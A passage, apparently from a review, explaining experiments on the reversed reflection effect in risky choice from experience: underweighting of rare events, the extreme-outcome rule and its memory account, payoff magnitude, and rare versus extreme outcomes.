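Underweighting does not seem to come only from not knowing that a rare event is possible, because it can also appear when people are told the odds. In an experiment Erev describes, people read that they could take a sure loss of 1 or a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, two options with the same average. They made 25 choices, and from the sixth trial on they saw the results of both options. They chose the gamble 49 percent of the time before any feedback and 65 percent of the time after five trials with feedback. They had been told about the loss of 20, but after five draws about 77 percent of them would not yet have seen it happen.

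The shift is consistent with underweighting, although people were almost evenly divided at the start, which shows no clear overweighting. Feedback can also change choices before people have learned anything from it. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) ran seven experiments with 540 people, who read the odds and made each choice ten times with feedback and ten times without. Feedback raised the share of risky choices by 6 to 11 percentage points but did not help people choose the option with the better average. When people knew in advance that they would see the outcomes, the increase generally appeared on the first choice.

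Nasioulas and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity when people see only the outcome of their own choice, and to anticipated regret when they see both outcomes. They also found that people were less likely to repeat a gamble after it paid out than after it paid nothing, the opposite of what simple learning from outcomes would produce. In their review of nine earlier studies of described gambles, people tended to take more risks with feedback, but the effects were often small and not all in the same direction.

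A general increase in gambling can't produce the reversed reflection effect, because raising the share of gambles chosen by the same number of points for gains and losses leaves the reflection score unchanged. Nasioulas and colleagues included losses in only one of their seven experiments. It had only 30 people, and they found no sign that feedback affected gambling differently for gains and losses.

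They also reanalysed the choices of 446 people in the larger study from which Erev's example comes. Feedback lowered risk taking by about 5 points when the gamble's better outcome had a chance of 25 percent or less, and raised it by about 15 points when that chance was at least 75 percent. Underweighting of rare events and regret, as Nasioulas and colleagues define it, both predict this pattern, so the data don't separate the two explanations. In their account of regret, people favour the option that gives the better outcome most of the time, much as in Blavatskyy's rule.

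### The prediction for even odds

In a choice between a sure 20 and an even chance of 40 or nothing, neither outcome of the gamble is rare. A sample of any size is as likely to contain more 40s than zeros as more zeros than 40s, and if it contains equal numbers, the two options tie. The simplified model therefore predicts that people will gamble half the time, for losses as well as gains, which gives a reflection score of zero. The full explorative sampler adds diminishing sensitivity, which pushes choices towards the ordinary reflection effect when payoffs are large, so neither version predicts a reversal with even odds.

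## The reversal with even odds, and where it disappears

Ludvig and Spetch tested the prediction that the reversal would not occur with even odds. They offered people a choice between a sure gain of 20 points and an even chance of gaining 40 or nothing, and the same choice with losses. People who learned from experience still took more risk over gains than over losses.

### The four-door experiment

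Participants chose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or 0 with equal probability. The other two doors took away the same amounts. Most trials offered either the two gain doors or the two loss doors, in random order, and participants saw only the result of the door they chose. Some trials offered a single door, so that everyone kept learning about all four. Others paired a gain door with a loss door, to check that people knew which doors gave points and which took them away. The same people also chose between descriptions of the options, with the gamble drawn as a pie chart, and saw no results.

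Of the 62 students, 56 passed the check. In the last round with descriptions, they mostly took the sure gain and gambled over losses. In the last round with doors, they did the opposite, a full reversal. However, Ludvig and Spetch's tests compared the rates of gambling with one another, not with 50%, so the evidence is stronger for a relative reversal than for a full one. Learning to maximise can't explain the result, because the safe and risky doors had the same average payoff.

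Winning or losing points on every click might also put people in a more emotional state than choosing between descriptions. In a second experiment, Ludvig and Spetch therefore trained people with feedback and then tested them without it. The 27 people they analysed still gambled more over gains than over losses when choosing between doors. With descriptions, the standard reflection effect was too small to be statistically significant.

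### Why the earlier explanations don't work here

Underweighting of rare outcomes can't produce this reversal, because neither outcome is rare. Sampling error is also an unlikely cause, because the single-door trials at the start gave everyone equal numbers of good and bad outcomes from each risky door. Over the whole first experiment, the better outcome came up 51.6 percent of the time for gains and 50.3 percent for losses.

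Recency doesn't explain the reversal either. Someone who responds mainly to the latest outcome will prefer the risky door after a good result and avoid it after a bad one, and with even odds both happen equally often. The hot stove effect could make people more cautious, but it would do so for both gains and losses, leaving the reflection score about the same. In the second experiment, people also had no new outcomes to respond to during the test.

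### The extreme-outcome rule

Ludvig and Spetch suggested that the biggest wins and losses count for too much when people learn from experience. In *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience* (2014), Ludvig, Madan and Spetch developed this into the extreme-outcome rule, that people overweight the best and worst outcomes in a given setting.

The four doors could produce −40, −20, 0, 20 or 40 points, so only 40 and −40 were extreme. According to the rule, someone considering the risky gain door thinks of the 40 more readily than the 0. If the 40 gets a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the door seems to be worth 24 points, more than the sure 20. If the −40 also gets a weight of 0.6, the risky loss door seems to be worth −24, worse than a sure −20. The person therefore chooses the risky door for gains and the sure door for losses.

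In this account, risk-taking depends on how an outcome ranks among the others, not on its sign or size. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch ran four experiments in which they changed the other options so that the same outcomes were sometimes the best, sometimes the worst and sometimes neither. People took more risk over relative gains only when the gamble could produce the best outcome in the setting, and less risk over relative losses only when it could produce the worst.

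A similar pattern can appear without any losses at all. Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2018), in *Living near the edge*, gave 55 people two pairs of gain doors and another 55 two pairs of loss doors. Every gamble had even odds:

| Setting | Safe option or gamble | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| All gains | 75, or 55/95 | 53% |
| All gains | 25, or 5/45 | 24% |
| All losses | −25, or −5/−45 | 53% |
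| All losses | −75, or −55/−95 | 35% |

In both settings, people were close to indifferent about the gamble with the best outcome and avoided the one with the worst. Diminishing sensitivity could explain part of the difference, because its effect on these gambles is stronger near zero. With an exponent of 0.88, an even chance of 5 or 45 is worth a sure 23.9, compared with its average of 25, while an even chance of 55 or 95 is worth 74.7, almost its average of 75. But diminishing sensitivity also predicts gambling over losses, so it can't explain why people avoided the −55/−95 gamble.

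### The evidence from memory

Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013), in *Remembering the best and worst of times*, proposed that the rule comes from a memory bias. After the choices, they asked people which outcome first came to mind for each risky door and how often each outcome had occurred. People named the extreme outcomes more often than the equally frequent middle ones, and overestimated how often the extremes had occurred.

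The same researchers repeated the four-door experiment on a larger scale in *The role of memory in distinguishing risky decisions from experience and description* (2016). The reflection scores of the 238 people they analysed averaged +8.7 points with descriptions and −9.7 with doors, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The reversal is fairly small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Memory was closely related to choice. People who first thought of 40 for the risky gain door chose it 37 percentage points more often than those who first thought of 0. People who first thought of −40 for the risky loss door chose it 29 percentage points less often than those who first thought of 0. Both relationships held after the researchers adjusted for the outcomes each person had seen and their choices from description. Memory did not predict choices from description once the researchers adjusted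 for choices from experience.

This supports a role for memory that is specific to learning from experience, but it doesn't establish whether the memories or the preference came first. People answered the memory questions after making their choices, so those who already liked the gamble may have remembered its wins better.

If the bias depends on memory, it might fade as people forget. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, Guo, Simonsen and colleagues (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 277 people. Participants learned about options such as a sure 25 or an even chance of 5 or 45, and matching losses, then later chose between them without feedback. They still took more risk with gains than with losses after delays of up to seven days. Any delay also made them slightly more cautious with both gains and losses.

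### What counts as extreme

An outcome such as 95 might stand out because it is the highest, or because few other outcomes are close to it. In *Living near the edge*, Ludvig and colleagues tested these explanations by adding gambles with outcomes just one point from the extremes. When all outcomes were gains, the added outcomes did not weaken the effect, and people treated gambles with near-extreme outcomes much like those with extreme ones. Being near the edge of the range therefore seems to matter more than being distinctive.

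The same paper has weaker evidence for the reversal when the setting included both gains and losses. Offered a sure 45 or an even chance of 15 or 75, people without the close neighbours gambled only 7.1 points more often over gains than over losses. That difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, and it was not reliable across all 202 people. In the all-gains setting, the corresponding gap between the high and low pairs was 29.8 points. Diminishing sensitivity may partly explain the contrast, because it widens the gap between high and low gains but works against a reversal between gains and losses.

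Holwerda and Newell (2020), in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, asked whether outcomes matter more the further they are from the centre of the range. They gave 210 students a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 10 or 90, the worst and best outcomes in the experiment. For some students, the other options paid close to 10, so 90 was the outlier. For the rest, the other options paid close to 90, so 10 was the outlier.

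If distance from the centre drives choice, people should gamble more when the 90 is the outlier. They gambled slightly less, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet the outlier was more likely to be the first outcome that came to mind. This is a problem for the memory explanation, because the bias in memory did not produce a matching bias in choice. Holwerda and Newell suggest that different processes may drive memory and choice, or that the lopsided range created some other preference that hid the effect.

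In a second experiment, with 130 students, neither of the gambles analysed could produce the best or worst outcome. People still took more risk with the higher-paying pair, which counts against the idea that only the very best and worst outcomes matter. But moving one of each gamble's outcomes further from the centre did not increase the difference in risk-taking, although the distance account predicts that it would. The rule describes many of the choices, but it is still unclear what makes an outcome extreme.

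### Learning more from good surprises

The review *The description–experience gap* mentions another possible explanation, that people learn more from outcomes that are better than expected than from outcomes that are worse. In the running-value model, this means using two learning rates, α⁺ for good surprises and α⁻ for bad ones:

new value = old value + α⁺ × surprise, if the surprise is good

new value = old value + α⁻ × surprise, if the surprise is bad

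The surprise is the latest payoff minus the old value. With even odds, the running value settles around the point where the upward and downward adjustments cancel. If α⁺ is 0.3 and α⁻ is 0.2, the risky gain door settles around 24, because 0.3 × (40 − 24) equals 0.2 × (24 − 0). The person therefore prefers that door to a sure 20.

For losses, the better outcome is 0. The risky loss door settles around −16, which is better than a sure −20, so the person gambles there too. Swapping the two rates gives 16 for the risky gain door and −24 for the risky loss door, which predicts that the person will avoid both gambles. Asymmetric learning can therefore raise or lower risk taking overall, but it can't produce the reversal unless the asymmetry changes direction between gains and losses.

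### Larger payoffs

If only an outcome's rank matters, multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change people's choices. In *Magnitude and incentives*, Konstantinidis, Taylor and Newell (2017) tested this by multiplying the four-door payoffs by 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. In one experiment, 98 students played for points alone, and in another, 104 played for money. The table gives the share of risky choices over gains minus the share over losses, so a positive number means a reversal.

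| Safe amount, larger risky amount | Points only | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| 20, 40 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 200, 400 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| 2,000, 4,000 | −1.9 | −11.5 |

The reversal weakened as the payoffs grew, and in the paid experiment the largest payoffs produced the standard reflection effect. Each condition had only about 25 people, so the individual figures are imprecise. The figure of 1.2 for the original payoffs, for example, rises to 10.1 in the last two of the five blocks.

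The size of the numbers seems to matter more than the money. In the paid experiment, a point was worth 0.1 cents in the three smaller conditions and 0.01 cents in the largest. Gains of 400 and 4,000 points were both worth 40 cents, yet the results went in opposite directions. Erev and colleagues had already found that multiplying the points by 100 and dividing each point's cash value by 100 can change people's choices.

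Konstantinidis and colleagues suggest that diminishing sensitivity competes with the extra weight on extreme outcomes. A value function with a fixed exponent can't explain the change by itself, because multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves the options in the same order. One of their proposals is that people add a fixed number of points to an extreme outcome before valuing it. With an exponent of 0.88, this bonus must be about 10 percent of the larger payoff to reverse the preference. It must be about 4 points when the payoff is 40 but about 400 when the payoff is 4,000, so a fixed bonus eventually becomes too small to reverse the preference. Alternatively, sensitivity may diminish faster when the numbers are large.

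### Separating gains from losses

The reversal with even odds also seems to depend on mixing gain and loss choices. Konstantinidis and colleagues note that the standard effect returned in earlier work, including work by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, when people faced gain choices and loss choices in separate blocks.

The extreme-outcome rule may explain why the reversal disappears when a block has only gains or only losses. With only gains, the possible outcomes are 0, 20 and 40, so 0 is now the worst and 40 the best. Both come from the risky door, and if they gain equal weight, the two biases cancel out. The same happens with only losses, where 0 is the best outcome and −40 the worst. Diminishing sensitivity can then produce the ordinary reflection effect. Barron and Erev's reversal did not depend on mixing gains and losses, since their participants had only two buttons in each problem.

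Konstantinidis and colleagues also cite Erev and colleagues' 2008 paper as evidence for the effect of separate blocks, but its three experiments included no problems with only losses. They compared gambles with only gains to gambles with both gains and losses. When offered a sure 1,000 points or an even chance of 2,000 or nothing, people took the sure gain 70 percent of the time. This shows risk aversion over large gains in a separate block, but not how people would choose between the matching losses.

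*Framing From Experience* (Gonzalez and Mehlhorn, 2015) reports no reversal in a related problem, in which 600 people are expected to die from a disease. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The loss version describes the same outcomes as deaths. Separate groups learned about the gain and loss versions by sampling, and then each person made one choice. The gamble was chosen by 38 percent of people in the gain version and 51 percent in the loss version, and neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent.

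Gonzalez and Mehlhorn then fixed the number of samples. After 5 samples, people gambled 40 percent of the time with gains and 36 percent with losses. After 100, the figures were 45 and 62 percent, so more experience brought back the standard pattern. These results do not directly test the reversed reflection effect, because the gain and loss versions describe the same outcomes instead of turning gains into equal losses. The study also used large numbers and separate groups, conditions in which the even-odds reversal tends to disappear.

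### Rare outcomes against extreme outcomes

When an outcome is both rare and extreme, the two explanations make opposite predictions. Small samples tend to miss the outcome, while the extreme-outcome rule gives it extra weight. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) compared the two influences in 241 people. Everyone faced both gains and losses, with full feedback. One group had a gamble in which 0 was rare, and the other had a gamble in which 40 or −40 was rare. The safe option always matched the gamble's average.

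| Safe option or gamble | Risky choices, gains | Risky choices, losses | Reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, or 90% chance of 40 | 91.3% | 6.7% | −84.6 |
| 4, or 10% chance of 40 | 24.4% | 79.1% | +54.7 |

When 0 was rare, both explanations predicted a reversal, and the reversal was very large. When 40 was rare, the small-sample explanation predicted the ordinary reflection effect, while the extreme-outcome rule predicted a reversal. The results clearly showed the ordinary effect, so rarity had the stronger influence here.

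The results also give a rough estimate of how much more rarity mattered than extremity. The two gambles are mirror images. The first has a 90 percent chance of paying 4 points more than the safe option and a 10 percent chance of paying 36 less, while the second has a 90 percent chance of paying 4 less and a 10 percent chance of paying 36 more. If only rarity mattered, their reflection scores should be equal in size and opposite in sign. Assuming the two influences simply add up, rarity accounts for about 70 points in each score and extremity for about 15. Diminishing sensitivity can't explain those 15 points, because it would push both scores towards the ordinary effect.

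A model in which people rely on three past outcomes remembered at random predicts the right direction of preference for both groups, but the same strength in each. Mason and colleagues came closer to the observed pattern by making the best and worst outcomes 5 percent more likely to enter the sample.
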